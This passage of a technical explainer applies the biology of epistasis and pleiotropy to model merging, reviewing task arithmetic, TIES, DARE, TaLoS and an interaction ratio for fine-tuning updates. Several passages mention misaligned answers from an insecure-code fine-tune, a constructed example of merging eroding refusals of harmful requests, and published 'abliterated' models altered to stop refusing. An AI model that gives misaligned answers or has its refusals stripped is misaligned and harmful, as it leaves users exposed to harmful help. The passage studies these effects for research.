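Here g is the gradient of f, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which give the change in the slope for one weight as another weight changes. The formula for Δb looks the same. With both updates,

f(θ₀ + Δa + Δb) ≈ f(θ₀) + gᵀΔa + gᵀΔb + ½ΔaᵀHΔa + ½ΔbᵀHΔb + ΔaᵀHΔb

Putting these into ε = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00) cancels everything except the last term:

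ε ≈ ΔaᵀHΔb

*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also gives an exact version, which averages ΔaᵀHΔb over the parallelogram whose corners are the four models. *Physical constraints on epistasis* (Husain and Murugan, 2019) uses the same second-derivative expression for proteins, but replaces the updates with the shifts that each mutation causes in the protein's structure.

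The terms that involve only one update cancel in ε, so an update can have a strongly nonlinear effect without interacting with another. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, takes the same four-way difference inside the network and notes that separate effects grow with the strength of each update, while the interaction grows with the product of the two strengths. Halving both updates therefore roughly halves their separate effects but cuts ε to about a quarter, and halving three updates would cut a three-way interaction to about an eighth. Kim and Wang argue on similar grounds that interactions among pairs and triples dominate when updates are small.

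Perpendicular updates can interact, although researchers who merge models often check for perpendicularity on the theory that such updates should not affect each other. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both 0 in the base model, and its behaviour is f(x, y) = xy. Update A raises x by 1 and update B raises y by 1. The updates are perpendicular because they change different weights. Neither update alone changes f, because the other factor is still 0, but together they raise f to 1, so ε = 1. The four values of f (0, 0, 0 and 1) are the same as in the toy landscape from the protein debate. Two identical updates that each raise x by 1 are parallel, yet they give ε = 0 because y stays at 0.

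The ordinary angle is a reliable guide only if H acts the same way in every direction. It does in Fisher's model when fitness is minus the squared distance from the best point. In that case, ε is −2 times the scalar product of the two arrows, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks, where each task has its own geometry and ordinary perpendicularity is enough only in a special case. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves that when two capabilities conflict, splitting the weights into perpendicular parts cannot remove the conflict without damaging at least one of the capabilities.

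By contrast, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that pushing updates closer to perpendicular during training reduces interference. Both can be true, since a method may reduce interference on average without guaranteeing anything about a particular pair of updates.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights, H would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, but testing the four models gives ε directly, without writing out H. *MAP* (2024) describes another method, which fits a quadratic function to the scores of about 20 merged models that contain the two updates at different strengths. The coefficient on the product of the two strengths estimates the interaction.

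The second-derivative formula is an approximation that can fail for large updates. According to *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), the curvature term dominates interference only for updates of intermediate size, and a third-order term dominates for large ones. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026), adding a counting-and-probability update at half strength to a number-theory update lowered the number-theory result from z = 3.41 to z = 2.65. Adding it at full strength lowered the result to z = −0.74, which erased the gain. Doubling one update should only double ΔaᵀHΔb, but the drop grew more than fivefold. Some of that drop may be the added update's own effect on number theory, which ε would exclude.

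### Pleiotropy and epistasis

The insecure-code experiment involved only one update, so its misaligned answers are an example of pleiotropy. No measure of interaction between updates can detect them.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the difference. Update A comes from fine-tuning on insecure code and update B from fine-tuning on medical questions. The values of ε are in percentage points.

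| Behaviour | Base | A only | B only | Both | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct medical answers | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 95% | 94% | 93% | 60% | −32 |

The misaligned answers are a serious side effect of A, but ε is 0 because B makes no difference to them, so a developer who looked only at interactions would miss them. Testing each update separately would not reveal the loss of refusals, which is almost entirely due to epistasis.

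Pleiotropy can also make a merge fail without any epistasis. Ji and colleagues construct two perpendicular updates, each of which improves its own task by one unit and worsens the other by two. The effects add exactly, so ε = 0 on both tasks, yet the combined model is one unit worse than the base model on each. A failed merge is therefore not in itself evidence of epistasis. Epistasis can also occur without pleiotropy. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, simulated organisms in which each gene controlled exactly one trait. Fitness still showed widespread epistasis because it depended on how the traits combined.

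Dividing a single update into parts lets us study its side effect as epistasis. Suppose Δa = Δa₁ + Δa₂, where Δa₁ contains the changes to the model's early layers (processing stages) and Δa₂ contains those to its late layers. The update's curvature term, ½ΔaᵀHΔa, then includes Δa₁ᵀHΔa₂, which is an interaction between the two parts. If the model gave misaligned answers only when both parts were present, ε between them would be large.

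The value of ε depends on how the update is divided, and no division is obviously correct. Unlike DNA, which is made up of letters, an update has no natural unit between a single weight and the whole. *AdaRank* (2025) divides updates mathematically into directions. A rank-32 LoRA update has at most 32 of these for each table of weights. *AdaRank* adds one direction at a time to a model that already contains the other tasks' updates and measures the change in error. Dividing the training examples into groups is harder to interpret, because each group needs its own fine-tuning run and the resulting updates may not add up to the original one.

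A side effect also involves epistasis if it depends on the base model. Rearranging the formula for ε gives the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, extends this comparison by calculating how much the effect of one mutation varies across many backgrounds. One could do the same with language models by adding a single update to many fine-tuned versions of one base model.

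Comparing the insecure-code results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is a weaker test. The two models have different weights, so nobody can add the same update to both. Fine-tuning each on the same data produces two different updates, and either the update or the background could explain why the results differ.

### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike mutations, gradient descent updates are directed toward reducing a loss. This doesn't affect ε, but it weakens comparisons with random landscapes such as those of the NK model, because the updates are not a random sample of possible weight changes.

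The mutations in biologists' landscapes are often not a random sample either, since many have already survived selection. Blanquart and colleagues calculate that beneficial mutations from separate populations have negative epistasis on average when the populations are far from the best point in Fisher's model. Two fine-tuning updates with similar purposes might show the same pattern. Ji and colleagues come closer to biology by making 5,000 random changes to a model's weights and selecting those that improve its performance on a task, without gradient descent.

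A fine-tuning run of several hundred steps is also a much larger change than a single mutation. Merging two fine-tuned models may be more like crossing two populations that have evolved apart. Bank explains that each population accumulates mutations that work together, but natural selection has never tested the combinations that appear in their hybrids. By one estimate, two species of fruit fly have more than 100 genome regions with incompatibilities that kill hybrids. ε still applies to such large changes, but it becomes the net result of many smaller interactions.

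Because weights are continuous, the 2^n models are only a few points in a much larger space, and separate peaks among them need not be separate peaks in that space. Suppose a behaviour depends on one weight x and has the score −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. The base model has x = 0, and updates A and B each add 1. The scores of 00, 10, 01 and 11 are then −1, 0, 0 and −1, which is reciprocal sign epistasis with two peaks, 10 and 01. But the underlying curve is smooth and has only one maximum, and both peaks are at that point.

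Hwang and colleagues show that in Fisher's model the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of mutations, even though the underlying surface has only one. A count of peaks among merged models therefore describes the chosen set of updates, and we cannot infer from it that the underlying surface is rugged. Further fine-tuning can also move a model off such a peak in other directions. Developers can add several updates at once and skip the intermediate models, so the share of uphill paths is informative only if they add updates one at a time and keep each only if it helps.

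Developers can also scale updates, whereas a mutation is either present or absent. In the example with the single hill, adding both updates at half strength puts x at exactly 1, and the conflict disappears. Zhu and colleagues test each pair at seven strengths from 0 to 1.2, which takes 49 models instead of four. With scaling, ε is still defined but depends on the strengths. If B has strength β, a small update A has an effect of roughly gᵀΔa + βΔaᵀHΔb. When the two terms have opposite signs, A can switch from helpful to harmful as β increases, so a report of sign epistasis between two updates needs to include their strengths. Developers can still build a landscape by treating each strength as a different variant at the same site, just as DNA has four possible letters at each position, but seven strengths would require 7^n models for n updates.

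Finally, a language model has many behaviours and no single fitness. Bank notes that many biological experiments also measure something other than fitness, such as fluorescence or drug resistance. Language models, however, have no equivalent of an organism's reproductive success. One can still calculate ε separately for each behaviour, but peaks and uphill paths require a ranking of the models. When several behaviours matter, that means combining them into one score.

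The choice of overall score can create epistasis even when updates have additive effects on every behaviour. Suppose a base model scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and each of two updates adds 2 to helpfulness and subtracts 1 from safety, whether applied alone or together. If the overall score is helpfulness times safety, the base model scores 3, either update alone raises the score to 6, and both together give 5. Each update therefore raises the score on its own but lowers it when the other is already present. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, and it results from pleiotropy (each update affects both behaviours) combined with multiplying the two scores. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) points out that reciprocal sign epistasis cannot occur if fitness depends on one additive trait and always rises with it, but can occur with two traits. If the overall score were helpfulness plus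 safety, the base model would score 4, either update would give 5, and both would give 6, so there would be no epistasis.

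## How well do separately trained updates add up when models are merged?

When developers merge models by adding their updates, the weight changes add exactly, but the changes in behaviour may not. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted one model that could do several jobs. They measured how useful the merged model was, not how far its change in behaviour differed from the sum of the changes each update caused separately.

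### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that simple arithmetic on task vectors can change a model's behaviour in useful ways. Their method first computes a combined vector τ, then adds it to the base weights θ₀ at a chosen strength λ:

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ

There are three ways to build τ:

- Addition uses τ = τ_A + τ_B, to give the model two skills.
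- Negation uses τ = −τ_A, to remove a skill or a habit.
- Analogy uses τ = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), to reach a task D that relates to C as B relates to A.

Scaling means changing λ. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 stops halfway.

To test how well updates add up, Ilharco and colleagues took eight copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different image task, such as recognising car models, traffic signs or handwritten digits. They merged every possible subset and divided each merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned for that task. Merged pairs averaged 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight averaged 91.2%.

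To test negation, "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting weight change (the task vector) from the original model lowered its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding the task vector raised the toxic share by 52 points, while subtracting it lowered the share by only 4, partly because the share cannot fall below zero.

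The side effects of negating a vector also depend on the strength of the negation. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers negated edits from one image model to another and measures the damage to unrelated tasks. At half strength, negation lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.7 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At full strength, the drops were 35.2 and 6.7 points. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadrupled the side effect, as one would expect if the curvature term, rather than the slope, caused most of it. Beyond full strength, accuracy on the target and on the unrelated tasks fell at about the same rate.

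Analogy comes closest to the way biologists think about epistasis. Suppose a developer wants a model that can tell positive from negative Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer can fine-tune one model on the labelled Amazon reviews and two more on unlabelled text from each site, then compute

τ(Yelp, sentiment) = τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

This analogy predicts the fourth corner of a square from the other three, as a biologist would predict a double mutant's trait by assuming that ε is 0, except that it predicts weights instead of a trait. With Amazon reviews as the target, it raised the accuracy of T5-base, a Google text model, from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% from training on labelled Amazon reviews. With the larger T5 model and Yelp reviews as the target, it closed only 0.1 points of the 0.5-point gap to training on labelled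 reviews.

### Why retained accuracy does not measure ε

Suppose the base model recognises 50% of cars, update A raises this to 90%, and the model with both A and B recognises 80%. The merged model has kept 89% of the specialised accuracy. To calculate ε, we also need to know what B does to car recognition on its own:

| Car recognition with B alone | Additive prediction for A and B | Actual | ε |
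|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 80% | +10 |

Retained accuracy is the same in all three cases, although ε is negative in the first and positive in the third. In the second, B makes the model worse at recognising cars whether or not A is present.

A merged model can also keep most of the specialised models' accuracy while losing much of what fine-tuning gained, because the base model is often fairly good already. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task test on a small version of CLIP, and the merged model kept 76.5% of the specialised accuracy. But the base model scored 48.4%, the merged model 71.4% and the specialised models above 90%, so merging kept only about half of the improvement.

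Ilharco and colleagues chose λ, the factor that scales the updates, by trying several values on held-out data and keeping the best. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the best value is typically below 1, which weakens the updates. Retained accuracy is therefore measured at the most favourable strength, so two updates could interfere badly at full strength and still score well.

### The low-loss region

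Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so it is surprising that adding weights works at all. One explanation starts from linear mode connectivity, which researchers first observed in networks trained on the same task. If two such networks share the early part of their training, the loss (the error that training minimises) usually stays low along the straight line between their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of their pretraining, and they are often connected in the same way. In this account, merging works because the fine-tuned models and the points between them lie in one broad low-loss region.

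Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, describe a stronger property called cross-task linearity. At each layer, the output of a model halfway between two fine-tuned models is approximately the average of their two outputs. The halfway model has the weights

½(θ₀ + Δa) + ½(θ₀ + Δb) = θ₀ + ½Δa + ½Δb

which is the base model with both updates at half strength. The model that defines ε has both at full strength, and it does not lie on the line between the two fine-tuned models.

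Linear mode connectivity can therefore be perfect even when ε is large. In the earlier example of a single smooth hill, each update alone moves the model to the top, so the two fine-tuned models are at the same point and the line between them never leaves the top. Adding both updates overshoots the top, which makes ε −2.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this lets them be added together without much interference.

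Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, proved a result that shows how much the angle matters. If the strengths of the updates add up to 1, merging raises the loss on any task by at most

hC(1 + c)

where h is the sharpest curvature of that task's loss near its fine-tuned model, C is the largest squared length of any update, and c is the largest cosine between two updates, ignoring signs. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular updates and cannot exceed 1, so the angle can at most double the limit. Halving the length of every update cuts the limit to a quarter. Small updates and flat loss surfaces are thus more important than perpendicularity, at least for this guarantee. The result does not cover merges that add several updates at full strength.

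### Weight disentanglement

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's output is nearly a linear function of them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the base weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here x is an input, f is the model's output, and ∇f is its gradient. Adding the eight task vectors to the linear approximation instead of the real model lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%. Merged CLIP models must therefore use the nonlinear part.

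They instead proposed weight disentanglement, where each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. A model with updates for cars and satellite images would treat a picture of a car exactly as the car model does, a satellite image as the satellite model does, and anything else as the base model does. Each update's effect on its own inputs can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Weight disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned networks that started from random weights, the specialised models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but merging them gave 5.5%, about the same as with no training.

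To measure how far a pair of updates departs from this ideal, they defined the disentanglement error:

ξ(α_A, α_B) = E_A[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A), f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B))] + E_B[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α_Bτ_B), f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B))]

The α's are the strengths of the two updates. E_A and E_B are averages over inputs from tasks A and B. For classification, dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 otherwise. If adding B's update changes 4% of the predictions on A's inputs, and adding A's update changes 7% of the predictions on B's inputs, ξ is 0.11. For CLIP, ξ was small near the base model and grew when the strengths exceeded 1.

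On inputs from task A, ε is the effect of B when A is present minus its effect when A is absent:

ε = [f(11) − f(10)] − [f(01) − f(00)]

ξ uses only the first bracket and ignores its direction, so a corrected mistake counts as much as a new one. If B changes the same predictions with or without A, ξ is above 0 even though there is no epistasis. Conversely, B might change predictions on A's inputs when added alone but not once A is present, as with the genes for brown hair and baldness. ξ could then be 0 despite epistasis. Complete disentanglement at every strength, including zero, makes both brackets 0. It therefore rules out epistasis on the inputs of both tasks, and also rules out pleiotropic effects of one update on the other's task.

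For unintended behaviour, the choice of inputs is a more serious limitation. Computing ξ for a coding update and a medical update requires only coding and medical questions. This would leave out questions about philosophy and marriage, which drew the strangest answers from the insecure-code model. The full definition also requires the model to behave like the base model on other inputs, but the insecure-code update violates that requirement on its own.

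### Training in the tangent space

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the linear approximation was better disentangled but less accurate than the original model. It is better disentangled partly because update B shifts its output on each input by τ_Bᵀ∇f(x; θ₀), whether or not A is present. The updates' effects on the raw output scores, from which the model picks a label, therefore add exactly, and ε for those scores is 0. B can still directly change the outputs on A's inputs. But when the researchers trained the linear model on satellite images, the mathematical components it used were much stronger on those images than on pictures of cars, so the direct effects on other tasks should be fairly small.

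Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself, a method known as training in the tangent space, recovered most of the lost accuracy. With all eight tasks merged, the share of the specialised models' accuracy that the merged model retained rose from 76.5% to 85.4% for the smallest of three CLIP models and from 88.8% to 93.5% for the largest.

The remaining loss of 14.6% on the smallest model occurred even though the raw scores added exactly, so epistasis in those scores cannot have caused it. It must have come from the updates' direct effects on each other's tasks and from the researchers adding the updates at reduced strength.

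Training in the tangent space makes merging worse in some language models. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, found that it lowered retained accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0% for T5-Large. They point out that an update to a linearized model can still affect inputs from other tasks.

### Attempts to reduce interference

TIES edits the task vectors before combining them. Suppose four updates change one weight by +0.03, +0.02, −0.02 and +0.0001. TIES first trims each update by setting its smallest changes to zero, which removes the +0.0001. It then finds the dominant sign, here positive, and discards the −0.02. Finally, it combines the remaining two changes. In a plain average, the negative change would have cancelled part of the positive ones.

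DARE instead deletes a random selection of each update's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90%, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten. According to *AutoMerge* (2026), DARE can remove up to 99% of an update's entries without loss of ability. The formula ε ≈ ΔaᵀHΔb gives no reason to expect this thinning to prevent interactions, even though two updates that each lose 90% of their entries overlap at only about 1% of the weights. Each thinned update equals the original on average, so if DARE makes its random choices for the two updates independently, the average value of ΔaᵀHΔb is unchanged. The thinned updates can still interact through different weights, as in the earlier example where f = xy.

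Other researchers change the training so that the updates add up better when merged. Iurada and colleagues looked for weights that barely affect the model's output when changed slightly. Removing the 10% with the least effect hardly changed performance on any task, whichever task they had used to choose the weights. Their method, TaLoS, trains only weights with little effect on the output and freezes between 90% and 99% of the model. Such an update should have little direct effect on other tasks. The loss also stays fairly flat as these weights change, which should keep interactions between updates small.

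The table shows their results for merging on the smallest CLIP model and on T5-Large. Each pair of numbers gives the merged model's average accuracy, then the share of specialised accuracy it retained.

| Method | CLIP, smallest model | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 71.3% / 76.9% | 75.4% / 85.3% |
| DARE | 70.9% / 76.6% | 76.2% / 86.5% |
| TIES | 74.8% / 82.8% | 74.3% / 86.4% |
| Tangent-space training | 76.7% / 85.9% | 69.4% / 79.0% |
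| TaLoS | 79.7% / 90.7% | 79.1% / 90.6% |

DARE made almost no difference to the accuracy of the merged CLIP model. TIES raised it considerably but slightly lowered the accuracy of the merged T5 model. TaLoS did best on both models in a comparison run by its own developers.

Lee and colleagues treated the updates that others will later add to a model as a disturbance, because a developer fine-tuning it for one task doesn't know what they will be. At each training step, their method shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, then reduces the loss at the shifted point. This favours flat regions, where adding another update does less harm. With plain task arithmetic, accuracy after merging eight tasks rose from 68.2% to 69.5% on one CLIP model and from 73.4% to 76.8% on another. They also found that the disentanglement error of ordinarily trained models was much higher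 when they merged eight tasks than when they merged two, so good results for pairs are weak evidence about larger merges.

### Merging public language models

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) notes that developers had used merging to build language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but that most formal studies had combined only two or three fairly small models. Those studies also tended to merge updates that the researchers had trained themselves for clearly separate tasks.

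Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged models that other people had published. They took 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. The versions of the smallest Llama model included ones fine-tuned for mathematics, for coding and for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. For each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, merged each subset with several methods, and also merged all 12. They tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

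They compared six methods. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, these were:

- Model Stock, which stays closer to the base model the more the updates point in different directions.
- TSV-Merge, which keeps the strongest directions of each update and makes them perpendicular to those of the others. *Model Merging* derives it from the observation that task vectors, like gradients, are concentrated in a few directions.
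- Iso-C, which gives every direction in the combined update equal weight.
- Subspace Boosting, an addition to other methods that strengthens the weaker directions.

The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
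| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the most reliable. About half of its two-model merges beat the base model, and every merge of six or more did. For three of the four base models, merges of four or more also beat the best single fine-tuned version on average. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, developed mainly on image models, got worse as the number of merged models grew.

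These gains are not evidence that a dozen updates add up at full strength, because Hitit and colleagues' version of task arithmetic divides the sum of the updates by their number. In a merge of 12, each update is applied at one twelfth of its strength. The updates were also nearly perpendicular. The sum of 12 perpendicular updates of equal length is about three and a half times as long as one of them, but their average is only 29% as long. When the researchers used the plain sum, accuracy fell rapidly as they increased λ. TSV-Merge and Iso-C likewise moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did.

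TIES may have the same drawback because of how it removes conflicts. Hitit and colleagues suggest that opposite changes in unrelated updates normally cancel, which keeps the merged model near the base, and that TIES prevents this cancellation by discarding the changes with the minority sign. They had to run TIES at a strength of 0.1 because its accuracy fell steadily at higher strengths.

The 12 fine-tuned models allow a rough check on additivity. On average, they scored 1.11 points below their base models. If the updates' effects were additive and proportional to strength, averaging all 12 updates would also have lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, but accuracy rose by 1.02. This difference of 2.13 points could come from interactions between the updates, or from each update's own effect not being proportional to its strength. For example, an update that lowers accuracy at full strength may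 raise it at one twelfth strength. Separating the two explanations would require testing each update alone at one twelfth strength.

The study also does not show how merging affects safety. At least one of the 12 versions of each base model had been "abliterated", meaning altered to stop refusing requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measured refusals, so they would not show whether a merged model that gained a point of accuracy had also become more willing to help with harmful requests.

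In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues chose the updates by subject, using three models specialised in mathematics and three in medicine. A merge of all six Qwen3 8B models did about as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three. They conclude that updates with clearly distinct roles combine with negligible interference, and that the problems in the main study came from mixing unrelated models at random. But averaging keeps merged models close to the base in both cases, so updates that interfere at full strength could have produced the same result.

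## How large is the interaction between two updates?

Zhu and colleagues took many pairs of updates and compared the language model that merges both with models that contain each update alone, at the same strength. Their study comes closest so far to measuring epistasis in fine-tuning.

Their main experiments used a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family from Alibaba. They trained separate LoRA adapters on school mathematics, coding, general instructions and safe responses to risky requests. They trained each one with three random seeds to check that the results did not depend on one lucky run.

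### The interaction ratio

For each pair of updates, Zhu and colleagues made 49 models with the weights

θ(α, β) = θ₀ + αΔa + βΔb

where the strengths α and β each take the seven values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. This 7×7 grid contains the base model, 12 models with one update at various strengths, and 36 models with both. The ordinary merge is the point where both strengths are 1.

They gave each model a set of prompts and recorded its logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. They looked only at the first word of the answer (strictly, the first token, which can be part of a word). If the updates did not interact, the logits of a model with both would be

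ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

This amounts to setting ε to 0. The prediction uses each update's measured effect at the strength in question, so a nonlinear response to one update alone does not count as interaction.

Suppose an answer must begin with "Yes" or "No", and the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each update alone doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Adding the changes in logits is equivalent to doubling the odds twice, which predicts odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, for both updates together. Adding the changes in probability would instead predict 47%.

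Zhu and colleagues then measured how far the real merged model was from the prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and about 0.69 for two sets with no words in common. The interaction ratio is

R = (average divergence from the additive prediction) / (average divergence from the base model)

Both averages cover all the prompts and all 36 models that contain both updates. Averaging before dividing keeps R from depending too much on prompts where the merged model hardly differs from the base.

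If the merged model in the example gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, its divergence is 0.005 from the prediction and 0.024 from the base, so R is 21%. Most people would say the merged model missed by half, because it moved 20 points from the base and ended 10 points from the prediction. R is smaller because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The square root of R is therefore a better guide to an interaction's size relative to the total change. An R of 1% corresponds to about a tenth of the change, and an R of 9% to about three tenths.

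The lengths of the updates also matter. A short update leaves the model near the base, where effects are close to additive, so a pair could get a low R just because its training runs changed the weights less. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled every task vector to the median length in its set of experiments, keeping its direction. But nobody trained the rescaled models, so R describes the directions of the updates more than the models that developers would merge. The rescaling made little difference to the main comparison on code and instruction prompts.

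### Code with safety, and code with mathematics

The main comparison pairs the same code update with either the safety update or the mathematics update, so any difference in R must come from which of those two is used.

On code prompts, R was 8.5% for code and safety and 2.5% for code and mathematics, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points on instruction prompts but only 0.1 points on mathematics prompts. The table gives this difference for each model. A dash marks a test the researchers did not plan.

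| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +6.2 | +6.0 | +9.5 | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| Instruction | +5.3 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| Safety | +5.5 | +2.0 | +3.9 | – | – |
| Mathematics | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | – | – |

Zhu and colleagues chose this comparison based on their exploratory 1.5B results, then fixed it before running the other four tests. In all four, the difference was positive for every seed on both code and instruction prompts, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. This is good evidence that the result is not limited to one model or to LoRA, although full fine-tuning gave smaller differences on the one model where they tried it.

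The interaction between two updates showed no simple trend with model size. On code and instruction prompts, it was greatest in the model with 7 billion weights, which counts against the idea that updates interact mainly because a small model lacks the capacity for both. On safety prompts, however, it was greatest in the smallest model.

On mathematics prompts, code and safety interacted 2.4 times as strongly as code and mathematics did (0.0055 against 0.0023), but their merged model had also moved 2.3 times as far from the base, so the ratios of interaction to movement were nearly equal, at 3.0% and 2.9%. On code prompts, the interaction was 4.7 times as large and the movement only 1.4 times. The near-zero difference on mathematics prompts also depends on measuring only the first word. In a separate test on public mathematics problems, the difference was 0.4 points for the first word, too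 small to distinguish from zero, but 1.9 points over whole reference answers.

### Predictions for untrained pairs

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether they could predict which pairs would interact most. They wrote down their predictions before training adapters for two new tasks, summarising news articles and translating English into French. They predicted a high R when either new task was paired with safety or instructions, a middling R with code, and a low R with mathematics. This gave four "high" pairs and two "low" pairs, and so eight comparisons between a high pair and a low one.

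All eight comparisons came out as predicted when R was averaged over six kinds of prompts. R ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the high pairs and was 6.1% and 8.5% for the low pairs. It was much larger on summarisation prompts than on the others, but all eight comparisons still hold without those prompts.

The eight comparisons share adapters, so guessing all eight correctly is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of occurring by coin toss. If the mathematics update interacts weakly with everything, for example, all eight comparisons become easier to get right. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the trained adapters fixed and reassigned the labels of the four original tasks (two "high", one "middle" and one "low"), which can be done in 12 ways. Only the real assignment scored eight out of eight, and the next best scored seven. The exact p-value is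 therefore 1/12, or 0.083, which is the lowest value this test could give. A stronger test would need more tasks.

The finer predictions were less accurate. High pairs beat middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the nine new pairs was 0.57. The high-against-low predictions were right every time on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only six times of eight on translation prompts, four of eight on code prompts and three of eight on mathematics prompts.

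The researchers based these predictions on their experience with the first four tasks. Simple summaries of the weights and similarities between the datasets did not predict how the new pairs would interact.

### How large is a large R?

To get reference values for R, Zhu and colleagues combined code updates with other directions of the same length. The figures are for the 1.5B model. The last column is the square root of R, which roughly estimates the interaction's size relative to the total change.

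| Combined with a code update | R | Approximate share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.1–0.5% | 3–7% |
| The mathematics update | 2.5% | 16% |
| The safety update | 8.5% | 29% |
| Another code update, from a different seed | 9.3% | 30% |

The random-direction result covers four kinds of prompts, and the others are for code prompts. The researchers had expected two runs of the same task to add almost perfectly, but this was the least additive combination of the four. The formula ε ≈ ΔaᵀHΔb suggests why. If Δb is nearly the same as Δa, adding it roughly doubles Δa, so any curvature along that update appears as an interaction, as in the earlier example of a single smooth hill. The 9.3% therefore reflects both how related the updates are and how curved the model's response is. It is not a ceiling for R, since the pair of safety and translation reached 38.7% on summarisation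 prompts.

The additive prediction is also valid only for merging by addition. When Zhu and colleagues merged the same updates with TIES, the combined weight change was only 40–70% as long as the plain sum. The additive prediction then overshot everywhere, and the apparent interaction grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7. R may therefore be high for a TIES merge just because TIES did not add the updates.

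### R has no sign

ε can be positive or negative, but R is a ratio of two distances and cannot be negative. It does not distinguish synergy, in which two updates together do more than the sum of their effects, from antagonism, in which they do less. The table returns to the example in which each update alone raises the probability of "Yes" from 20% to 33%.

| "Yes" with both updates | Interaction, measured in log-odds | R |
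|---|---|---|
| 60% | Synergy | 6% |
| 50% | None | 0% |
| 40% | Antagonism | 21% |
| 30% | Reciprocal sign epistasis | 313% |

The merged model differs from the prediction by 10 points in both the 60% and the 40% rows. R is higher for the antagonistic pair because its merged model is closer to the base, which makes the denominator smaller. In the last row, each update raises the probability of "Yes" on its own but lowers it when the other is present.

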